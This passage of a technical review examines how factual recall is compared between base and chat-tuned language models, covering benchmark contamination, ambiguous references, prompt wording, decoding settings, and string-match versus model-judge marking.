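*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced Google's FLAN model, measured how much such leaks affect scores. The researchers flagged every test question that shared a run of words (usually about 13) with the pre-training corpus of more than two trillion tokens, which came to 23% of TriviaQA and 3% of Natural Questions. Leaving out the flagged questions lowered the TriviaQA score from 62.2 to 62.0 and the Natural Questions score from 24.5 to 24.3. It follows that FLAN scored at most about a point higher on the flagged TriviaQA questions than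 on the others.

That is reassuring but not conclusive. A shared run of words doesn't mean the answer was nearby, and the method misses reworded copies, so some of the "clean" questions may also have leaked.

Leaks can matter more when they are larger or come later in training. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that adding whole test sets to the training data at a late stage substantially affected final scores. It also found that OLMo-2-1B, another open model, scored 4.3 points higher on benchmark items that appear word for word in its training data. Post-training comes last and uses far less text than pre-training, so a question set in the tuning data is probably a more serious leak than a quiz page in the pre-training data.

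### Question sets in the tuning data

Many developers have put closed-book question sets into their tuning data on purpose. FLAN was an early example of instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning on many existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Its closed-book group was Natural Questions, TriviaQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. To test FLAN on a group, the researchers trained a version without it, so their closed-book scores, unlike those of a model trained on the whole mixture, don't reflect tuning on these question sets.

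Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained the model T0 on prompts from a public collection, P3. The closed-book sets in its training data were HotpotQA and WikiQA, and two larger training mixtures added TriviaQA, WebQuestions and ARC. The researchers dropped HotpotQA's paragraphs because they made the input too long, so T0 was trained on HotpotQA in the same form that a closed-book test uses.

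The base model hasn't been tuned on the training questions, so the comparison favors the chat-tuned model. Suppose a base model answers 30% of the repeated third of Natural Questions, and tuning on the training questions raises this to the 77% that T5 reached. Its overall score then rises by about 15 points, though it may have learned nothing that helps with other questions. This is close to a worst case, since T5 was tuned only on question sets and a modern tuning mixture contains much else. Including only part of a training set doesn't remove the problem. Each repeated question in Natural Questions has 2.8 near-copies in the training set on average, so a mixture that includes a tenth of the set would still cover up to a quarter of the repeated questions.

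At least one more recent open mixture seems to continue the practice, though less visibly. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) breaks down the 939,344 examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, a well-known open recipe, and lists FLAN v2 under "Knowledge Recall". FLAN v2 enlarges FLAN and also draws on P3, so it probably includes some training questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Testers can sometimes check for themselves. In *Apertus 1.5*, for example, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) publish their supervised fine-tuning mixture, so anyone can search it for these question sets.

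Developers screen their mixtures, mainly to protect the benchmarks they report. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes removing overlaps with the team's own evaluations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a more detailed procedure. The team searched the tuning data for about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark item and dropped any example that contained at least half of them. This and earlier checks removed 4,187 examples from a mixture of about nine million.

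A filter like this works for long exam problems but not for short factual questions. The test question about Max's voice is exactly eight words long, so the filter has only one phrase to look for. The training version has "does" in place of "plays", so it doesn't contain that phrase, and the filter would miss the near-copy.

Practice questions seen during tuning can raise a chat-tuned model's score but not lower it, so they could fully explain a gain of a few points over the base model on TriviaQA or Natural Questions. They can't explain a loss, and the loss might have been larger without them.

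### Answers that a model can guess

A model can also be right without having seen the question or stored the fact. BERT, for example, correctly inferred an actor's native language from his name. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to spot such answers. Its test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, covering 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Each question comes with a measure of its subject's popularity, the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia article.

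If a model answers from stored knowledge, it should do better on popular subjects, which the web discusses more. Models did do better on popular subjects when asked about directors. When asked which country something is in, their accuracy was high and did not depend on popularity, which suggests that they were using clues in the names. When asked for the colour of something, they often gave the most common answer, red.

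Types of fact with few possible answers inflate a score. A tester can leave them out or report them separately. This is easy in PopQA, where every question is labeled with its type, but much harder in Natural Questions, where people ask about the same relation in many different ways.

### Questions with several right answers, or the wrong one

A model that knows a fact can still be marked wrong. It may fail to recall the fact, or the question may have more than one good answer, as many do. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, asked annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. In the test portion, 56% of the questions had at least two. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come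 out?" has two defensible answers.

Ambiguous questions can lower a model's score substantially. Of the test questions, 44% have one answer, 24% have two, 16% have three and 16% have four or more. A model that knew every fact and picked at random among the valid answers would score about 65% if the reference accepted only one. Real models should lose less, because some readings are more natural than others and some questions have several accepted answers. Still, when five annotators answered the same test question, two of them gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time, partly because they worded the same answer differently.

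Ambiguous questions can still bias a comparison between a base model and its chat-tuned version when both get the same questions, because tuning can change which interpretation a model answers.

Questions whose answers change over time cause similar trouble. Min and colleagues found that 13 of the 100 ambiguous questions they sampled depended on when someone asked them, such as "When does the new family guy season come out?" Natural Questions also includes "Who won last year's NCAA women's basketball?", with the answer South Carolina, the 2017 champion. A model with newer training data may give a more recent answer and be marked wrong. Post-training data is usually newer than pre-training data, so a chat-tuned model could score a few points lower than its base model because it is more up to date.

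Some reference answers are wrong. Natural Questions lists Rihanna as the answer to a question about who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. This looks like a misreading, since Ed Sheeran, who co-wrote the song, originally meant it for Rihanna to sing. Other questions have accepted answers that are too broad. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) shows that the accepted answers to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" include Italy.

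### Sorting questions by what the model has read

When a model's pre-training text is public, researchers can check whether its closed-book scores depend on what that text contains. *NanoKnow* does this for nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of 97 million educational web documents. For each of the 3,610 Natural Questions test items, the researchers retrieved the 100 documents that best matched the question and searched them for the reference answer. A language model then judged whether the text around each occurrence of the answer actually answered the question.

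The reference answer appeared in a retrieved document for 73.9% of the questions, and the judge confirmed 66.2%. The 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 19.6% of these supported questions correctly, but only 0.8% of the others, which suggests that lucky guesses and missed documents were rare.

Part of the gap comes from faulty questions, such as the ones about "Love Yourself" and last year's basketball. These tend to fall in the unsupported group because a document rarely confirms a wrong or outdated answer, and no model would score well on them. But they are unlikely to make up most of that group, which is a third of the test, so having seen the answer in training must account for much of the difference. Seeing the answer was often not enough, though, since the model missed four out of five questions that its training text could answer.

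Cohen and colleagues hid the names in the training text instead of sorting the questions. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 34.7% on LAMA and the one trained with names hidden scored 3.9%, much the same as at 3 billion. On closed-book questions from SQuAD, scores fell from 33.4% to 1.8%.

The method normally hides the names in the test questions too, but Cohen and colleagues list the same closed-book score, 2.9%, when the questions keep them. However, their discussion of this control covers only open-book results, and an identical score is suspicious, so it doesn't settle much. Models trained with only some of the names hidden are better evidence. These are their average scores on LAMA and SQuAD:

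| Share of detected names hidden in pre-training | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% |
| 75% | 9.0% |
| All | 2.9% |

A steady fall is expected if the scores depend on sentences that link names to facts. If the software hid each mention independently, hiding half of them would leave both names visible in only a quarter of the sentences that connect two names. The model still kept about 60% of its score, probably because the corpus states many facts more than once.

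### How often a fact appears, and how large the model is

How often a fact appears in the training data is one of the best predictors of whether a model knows it. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such effect because they answered almost no questions correctly, regardless of the number of supporting documents.

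Kandpal and colleagues had found the same pattern in much larger models. They defined a relevant document as one that mentions both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence, and counted these documents in several pre-training corpora. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000.

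Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer is a crude way to measure how often the training data answers the question. Of 300 such documents checked by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some of it. But mentioning both does seem to matter. Among questions whose subject and answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

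Questions about rare facts might also be harder, which would produce the same pattern. But Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators, who were given the relevant text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had had few, since the original model could seldom answer them anyway. This is strong evidence that training on the relevant documents causes a model to know the answers.

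Larger models also know more. In 2021, DeepMind compared a family of models up to the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and found that scale helped a lot with fact-checking and much less with logic and mathematics. Mallen and colleagues then showed that most of the benefit goes to well-known facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3's davinci-003 19%. The davinci-003 score is not directly comparable with the other two, because OpenAI had also trained that model to follow instructions, and it answered without the 15 solved examples that the others received.

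Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. That forecast now looks much too pessimistic. It assumed that only size would change, but training sets have grown too. Models of the time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 22 trillion. The strongest models in 2026 encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. However, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe persistent failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge.

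Most developers don't publish their training text, so testers usually can't count the documents relevant to a question. Wikipedia page views are a reasonable substitute, and counts from a public corpus may be another. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in five different corpora, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A question with few relevant documents in one large corpus therefore probably has few in most others.

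Popularity also matters when comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version, because a single average doesn't show which questions the losses come from. If the base model correctly answers only 15% of the least popular questions, the chat-tuned version can lose at most 15 points there, and a small drop in the average may come from a large drop on moderately well-known facts. Separate scores for each level of popularity would show this.

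## Putting the same question to a base model and a chat-tuned model

Testers have to turn each question into a prompt. A prompt that works well for a base model can work badly for its chat-tuned version, and vice versa, so a careless choice can make the scores of two models that store the same facts differ by ten or more points.

### What each model does with a bare question

Almost anything can follow a question in ordinary web text, and a base model's continuations are just as varied. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, gave the bare question "What am I thinking?" to DeepMind's Gopher, a base model, and sampled three continuations. One was a first-person story about lying awake at night, one read like a blog post about films to see, and one was a string of further questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe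 base models repeating the question, adding more questions, supplying background, or answering unhelpfully. A chat-tuned model usually just answers the question in a sentence or more.

Testers mostly use three forms of prompt. The table applies each one to a question that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used to test GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The accepted answer is the School of Visual Arts.

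| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Completion prompt | The school that Burne Hogarth established is the |
| Few-shot prompt | Q: What is the capital of Peru? A: Lima. Q: Who was the female member of Eurythmics? A: Annie Lennox. Q: What school did Burne Hogarth establish? A: |
| Chat-template prompt | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |

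The few-shot prompt is also text to continue, so it works with a base model, and it keeps the question in its original words. To use a plain completion prompt, someone has to rewrite the question as an unfinished statement. That is easy for a dataset built from Wikidata, where one pattern covers hundreds of facts, but laborious for Natural Questions. Chat templates often add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer recommends.

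A completion prompt can also leave the question open. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, wanted the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg and gave the base model Llama-2-7B the words "Peter Grünberg was born in". It continued with "Munich in 1939". The year is right, but a tester who looked only at the first word would have missed it. With two other laureates' birth years in front, the model gave 1939 at once. It did so even when those years were false, and when the examples were about people it had never read about. In this case, at least, the examples showed the model what kind of answer to give and supplied no useful facts. (Wu and colleagues' own method drops the connecting words and lists only names and years.)

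### How much examples alone change a base model's score

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of examples when they introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. They drew solved questions at random from each training set and placed them in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Rae and colleagues later repeated the test with Gopher, and the last column gives Gopher's score with 64 examples.

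| Model and question set | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3, WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Gopher, Natural Questions | 10.1 | 20.1 | 28.2 |

GPT-3's score on Natural Questions doubled when the prompt included examples, although the examples were about other questions. The extra answers must have come from the weights, so the score without examples badly understated what GPT-3 could recall. Some of the extra answers were probably ones it could already give, but in a form that exact match rejected. Its TriviaQA score changed much less, perhaps because TriviaQA accepts so many versions of each answer. For the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, it accepts "Duchamp", "Marcel du Champ" and even "r mutt".

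Most of the gain comes from the first few examples. Gopher scored 24.5 on Natural Questions with five examples, and another 59 added less than four points. Even with all 64, it tended to add extra information to its answers, and Rae and colleagues note that they marked many correct answers wrong because of this.

These scores are now historical, but the problem they reveal applies to any base/chat pair. If a tester gives the base model bare questions and the chat-tuned model its chat template, the tuned model could score 15 points higher without storing any more facts.

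### One fact, many wordings

Examples fix the form of the answer, but the wording of the question also affects accuracy. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reworded the fill-in-the-blank sentences of the early LAMA test. They took some wordings from Wikipedia and produced others by translating sentences into German and back. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in sentences about an athlete's position raised accuracy on those facts by 23.2 points. Using the best wording for each type of fact raised the overall score of BERT's larger version from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of wordings raised it to 43.9%.

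The score was 56.1% when a fact counted as known if any wording produced it. That figure overstates what the model knows, since a model with dozens of attempts will sometimes get the answer by luck. Some wordings also hint at the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that "is elected", which did better than "has the position of" in Jiang and colleagues' results, rules out professors and favours presidents.

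In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) used 328 expert-checked paraphrases covering 38 types of fact to test whether models answer consistently. A model should name the same channel for "Homeland premiered on" as for "Homeland originally aired on", for example. The larger version of BERT gave matching answers to 61.1% of such pairs of wordings, even though it only had to choose from a list of possible answers. It got 48.1% of the facts right with the standard wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with every wording. Any of these last three figures could serve as the share of facts that BERT knows.

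Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy only modestly, but individual answers switched between right and wrong, in the worst cases for more than 23% of questions. Often at least one paraphrase got a correct answer.

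Some of this switching could be chance, because a model that samples its answers may give different answers to the same prompt. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates chance from the effect of wording by giving four models seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording mattered more than chance in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness could hardly vary.

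Instructions about how to answer can change average accuracy too. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 models on facts with fixed answer options, changing only the surrounding words. An instruction to be concise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 26.5 points and raised that of granite-3.3-8b-instruct by 14.8. These are the extremes from a large table, and most shifts were smaller. Because the same instruction can help one chat-tuned model and hurt another, giving a base model and its chat-tuned version the same wording does not guarantee a fair test.

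If a tester reworded the questions that a base model gets right and its chat-tuned version gets wrong, the chat-tuned version would get some of them right. A tester who wants to say which facts were lost, not just how many, therefore needs several wordings of each question.

### Chat manners without tuning

If the interface matters this much, how much of the difference between the two models does it explain? In an early test, Rae and colleagues wrote a prompt that described Gopher's role and began a polite conversation. They compared the prompted model with a version of Gopher that they had fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred each model half the time.

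Lin and colleagues went further with a method they call URIAL. Their prompt contains a system prompt and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, and stays the same for every query. The examples have the manner of a chat assistant: they take up the question, list points with details and close with a friendly summary. One is about renewable energy, and another responds tactfully to someone who wants to torture a friend over stolen money. Lin and colleagues gave 1,000 instructions to base models with this prompt and to the chat-tuned versions, and had OpenAI models rate the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. These are the ratings for factual accuracy:

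| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL prompt | Chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Three fixed examples closed most or all of the gap. But a judge's rating of a long reply is a loose measure of factual recall, and the instructions included creative writing and coding tasks. The table is therefore good evidence that base models can behave like assistants, but much weaker evidence of how many facts either version can produce.

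Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the chat-tuned model write a reply by greedy decoding, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions. In the three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models they examined, only 5–7% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and these were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank".

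This result supports the view that tuning mainly changes style, but the test makes the base model look better than it would on its own, because at every step it is given the chat-tuned model's reply so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model is past the point where it might have written a blog post instead of an answer. A short factual answer also takes only a few tokens, so tuning could change many answers while changing a small percentage of all tokens.

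Lin and colleagues give one case where the answers did differ. When asked "Did Facebook corporate change its name?", Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt gave the new name, Meta, while the chat-tuned version denied any change. The researchers suggest that the tuning made the model forget. One question in one wording can't show that the tuned model forgot, since it might have given the right name if asked what Facebook's parent company is called.

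### A two-by-two design

A base model with a completion prompt differs from a tuned model with its chat template in both weights and interface. To separate the two effects, a tester can run each set of weights through each interface. The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Completion prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| **Base weights** | 40: what the base model recalls in the kind of text it learned from | Usually empty |
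| **Chat-tuned weights** | 34: what the tuned weights recall from the same prompt | 37: what the tuned model recalls in its normal use |

The usual comparison is between the base model's 40 with a completion prompt and the tuned model's 37 with its own template, a loss of three points. The tuned model scores 34 with the completion prompt, so changing the weights lowers the score by six points, and switching to the tuned model's template recovers three. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports all three scores for several pairs of models.

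The six-point loss in the completion column shows the effect of post-training under only one prompt format. The model may no longer recall some facts, or tuning may have made it worse at continuing plain text. Adding solved examples to the prompt makes the second explanation less likely, because they show the tuned model what form the answer should take. The chat template should then contain the same examples, or the comparison between the two columns will mix the effect of the template with that of the examples.

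Testers usually leave the base/chat-template cell empty because the template's markers mean little to a model that was not trained on them. If a tester filled it anyway and got 15, post-training would appear to add 22 points under the chat template, although most of that gain would come from the model learning what the markers are for. The cell is more informative for a model like *K2-Horizon*, whose mid-training included text in the chat template. For other models, the nearest substitute is a conversation written in plain text, such as the URIAL prompt. It shows whether a base model recalls fewer facts when it has to answer like an assistant, but not how it handles the template.

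### Choosing a prompt without inflating the score

Because wording affects scores, testers may try several prompts and report the best. If they choose it by its score on the test questions, that score tends to be too high, because some of it is luck. Suppose ten wordings are equally good, and any two of them give different answers to 17% of the questions, as happened with Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the ten will score about 4.5 points above its true accuracy on average. On TriviaQA's 11,313 questions, the excess would be less than half a point.

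The inflation doesn't cancel out in a comparison, because it is larger for a model whose answers vary more with wording and for whichever cell the tester worked on hardest. Trying ten completion prompts on the base model and one chat prompt on the tuned model favours the base model. Khalil and Mourad treated all their models alike, but they chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they used for scoring, and they acknowledge that their numbers are "a little too high".

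The remedy is to choose prompts on separate questions. Jiang and colleagues ranked their wordings on facts that did not appear in the test, and Brown and colleagues chose the number of examples on development questions where they could. Each cell should also get the same number of attempts. Reporting the average over all the wordings avoids the selection, but it includes some wordings that suit neither model.

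### Decoding settings

The tester also needs a rule for turning the model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed answer. Beam search keeps several partial answers and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. Brown and colleagues kept four, and Rae and colleagues kept five. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely ones.

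For a single answer per question, greedy decoding is the simplest choice for both models, because it removes one source of chance. Sampling once at a high temperature adds errors on facts that a model is unsure of. If tuning has made a model more confident in its first choice, the same temperature will hurt the base model more. Sampling makes more sense when the tester draws many answers and keeps the most common one. Khalil and Mourad drew at least 64 answers per question and found that temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 made little difference, but very low ones made the answers nearly identical and voting pointless.

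Where the tester cuts off the answer also matters. After answering, a base model often goes on to write the next question, so testers usually stop at the first line break. Rae and colleagues also cut at commas and full stops, a rule that, applied literally, would shorten Gopher's answer "25,700 years" to "25". A chat-tuned model tends to open with a remark or restate the question, so a limit of ten tokens may end the reply before the answer. A longer limit solves that but lets the model mention several candidates, which can raise its score if the marking only checks that the right one appears somewhere. Wu and colleagues warn that the number of tokens allowed strongly affects such scores.

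Reasoning is the setting most likely to differ between test conditions by accident. Few-shot prompts normally show answers without reasoning, so a base model answers at once, while many recent chat-tuned models reason at length by default. Testers can match the two by turning reasoning off, where the developer allows it, and reporting the tuned model's results with reasoning separately. If they leave reasoning on by mistake and keep the short output limit that suits a base model, the tuned model may run out of tokens before it answers and be marked wrong on a fact it could have given.

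## Marking the answers

Reading thousands of answers takes too long, so most testers mark them by comparing strings with a fixed rule or by using a second language model. A base model and its chat-tuned version often word the same fact differently, so the choice of marking method can determine which of them appears to know more.

### Three ways to compare strings

Exact match and token F1 come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. Current scripts normalise the model's answer and the reference before comparing them. *BOS Summary* (2026) puts both in lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduces repeated spaces to one. Exact match then requires the two strings to be identical.

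Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Its precision, *P*, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer. Its recall, *R*, is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference, and has nothing to do with recalling facts. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

or zero if there are no shared words. If a question has several accepted answers, the tester keeps the best score. Contains match asks only whether an accepted answer appears anywhere in the response.

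The table marks five invented answers to the TriviaQA question about the female member of Eurythmics, with "Annie Lennox" as the only reference.

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie Lennox. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The female member of Eurythmics was Annie Lennox, who sang alongside Dave Stewart. | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Lennox | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Annie Haslam | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
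| Probably Alison Moyet, but possibly Annie Lennox. | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |

The second answer has 12 words after normalisation, two of them in the reference, so *P* is 2/12, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.29. That is lower than the score for Annie Haslam, a different singer with the same first name. Only contains match gives the short answer and the chatty one the same mark, but it also accepts the last answer, which favours the wrong singer.

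Small details of the script can matter too. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition knowledge, found that removing articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so exact match cannot tell them apart. Contains match can accept wrong answers if the script searches for raw characters. "Nigeria" would match "Niger", and "I don't know" would earn a mark on a HotpotQA question whose answer is "no", because "know" contains "no". HotpotQA's own script has a special case for yes/no references, as *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) notes, but a tester who switches to contains match has to write a new one.

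### A ranking that depends on the rule

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, generated questions from Wikidata facts and checked 2,000 of them by hand. The models they tested included LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-7B, a chat-tuned version of it. Both used greedy decoding and received the same plain-text prompt, which asked for a concise answer without explanation.

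| Prompt | Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Contains match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | LLaMA-7B | 14.65 | 27.66 | 35.20 |
| No examples | Vicuna-7B | 24.65 | 33.33 | 33.25 |
| One example | LLaMA-7B | 33.25 | 39.73 | 34.15 |
| One example | Vicuna-7B | 31.15 | 38.30 | 33.80 |
| Ten examples | LLaMA-7B | 35.05 | 41.96 | 36.75 |
| Ten examples | Vicuna-7B | 31.00 | 39.23 | 34.65 |

Without examples, Vicuna leads by ten points under exact match, and LLaMA leads by two under contains match. The difference between a model's two scores is the share of questions on which it gave an accepted answer along with extra words. That share was about 21% for LLaMA and 9% for Vicuna, which was apparently better at following the request to be concise. Yuan and colleagues added contains match because they had noticed that base models gave long answers.

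When the prompt includes one solved example, LLaMA's exact-match score more than doubles, while its contains score barely changes. LLaMA then leads under all three marking rules, so Vicuna's earlier ten-point lead came from the form of its answers.

Contains match has the opposite bias, because it rewards answers that name several candidates. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, and each plausible guess has a 10% chance of being right. It scores 37% if it names one candidate per question and 51% if it names three different ones. A chat-tuned model that hedges can gain this way, and so can a base model that keeps generating text until it reaches the token limit.

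LLaMA probably gained little from this, since its score of 35.20 without examples is almost the same as its exact-match score with ten. Its two-point lead over Vicuna is small, about 40 questions out of 2,000, but it led by similar margins on the full set of 15,000 questions.

Falcon-40B is an exception to Yuan and colleagues' statement that contains match puts base models ahead even without examples. Without examples, it led its tuned version, Falcon-40B-instruct, by 26.55 to 21.95 under exact match but trailed by 30.90 to 40.25 under contains match. With ten examples, the base model led under both rules, and its contains score rose to 43.80. Without examples, then, it had often failed to give the right answer in any form, which no marking rule can correct.

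### How many right answers string matching rejects

Even people lose marks under exact match. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against those of others and reported 77.0% exact match. The mismatches were mostly due to inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Those people were copying answers from a passage, and a model that writes its own sentences has many more ways to differ from the reference.

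Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the size of this problem for the systems of that time. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Two of the researchers marked every distinct answer without knowing which system it came from, using a search engine when needed, and a third settled their disagreements. Ten of the systems retrieved documents. The other two were InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, with and without solved examples in its prompt.

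| InstructGPT's prompt | Exact match | Token F1 | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |

Exact match rejected more than four in five of the correct answers that InstructGPT gave without examples. It also greatly overstated the benefit of adding examples, which raised the model's score by 21 points under exact match but only four under human marking. InstructGPT with examples scored highest when people marked the answers, although a retrieval system had scored highest under exact match.

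Exact match had rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Half of these meant the same as the reference, for example "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% were answers to questions for which the reference listed only some of many possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Only about 10% gave the reference word for word inside an explanation, the case that contains match is sure to fix.

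String matching also mismarks newer models' answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people mark two recent models' answers to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Contains match rejected 19 of the right answers and accepted two of the wrong ones.

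### What a model judge sees

A model judge receives the question, the reference, the answer and a set of instructions, and returns a verdict. A widely used set of instructions from SimpleQA explains the task by example. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the judge should accept "sasha and malia obama" and reject "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". Contains match might reject the first answer because its names are in a different order from the reference, and would accept the last if the reference were "Malia".

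The judge needs to see the reference to mark answers accurately. On 500 pairs of answers in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that saw the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.645 when it had neither the reference nor a source text. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Part of the advantage comes from simple matching, because the right answers in that set repeat the reference.

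To find answers that are hard to grade, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had a judge grade each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the ones with the most disagreement. Approximate numbers caused disagreement, so they added an accepted range to each numerical reference. For example, the reference for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The judge rejected 8,333 under the old instructions, but the new range of 8,199 to 8,365 includes it. They also instructed the judge to label an answer "not attempted" if it lists several candidates without settling on one, which removes the reward for listing guesses.

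This third label can hide errors. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the judge applied it too readily to irrelevant answers and incoherent text, both typical of a base model that has drifted off the question. Plain accuracy is unaffected, because wrong and missing answers both earn no marks, but a score that penalises wrong answers more than missing ones would overstate the base model's performance.

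Some testers now use several models as judges. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) removes any reasoning from the answer so that a long trace does not distract the judges, then takes the majority verdict of three models from different companies.

### How far judges agree with people

The simplest check on a judge is percent agreement, the share of answers on which it gives the same verdict as a person. This can look good for a useless judge. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this:

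π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if they gave verdicts at random, in the proportions that the person and the judge used on average. In this example it is 90.5%, so π is slightly below zero, whereas a judge that always agreed with the person would score 1.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) tested 11 language models as judges of nine models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The nine included four base/chat pairs. Individual human markers matched the human majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a π of 0.96. The best judge had a π of 0.88. Judges with a π above 0.8 gave scores within five points of the human scores, but some that agreed with people more than 90% of the time were off by more than ten. The error also differed between the models being marked. Gemma 2B, a small judge,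 scored some too high and others too low.

In Thakur and colleagues' study, contains match agreed with people at a π of only 0.64, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that string matching and people ranked five systems quite differently. Thakur and colleagues gave every model five examples and asked the chat-tuned ones to be brief, which probably explains much of the closer match in their rankings.

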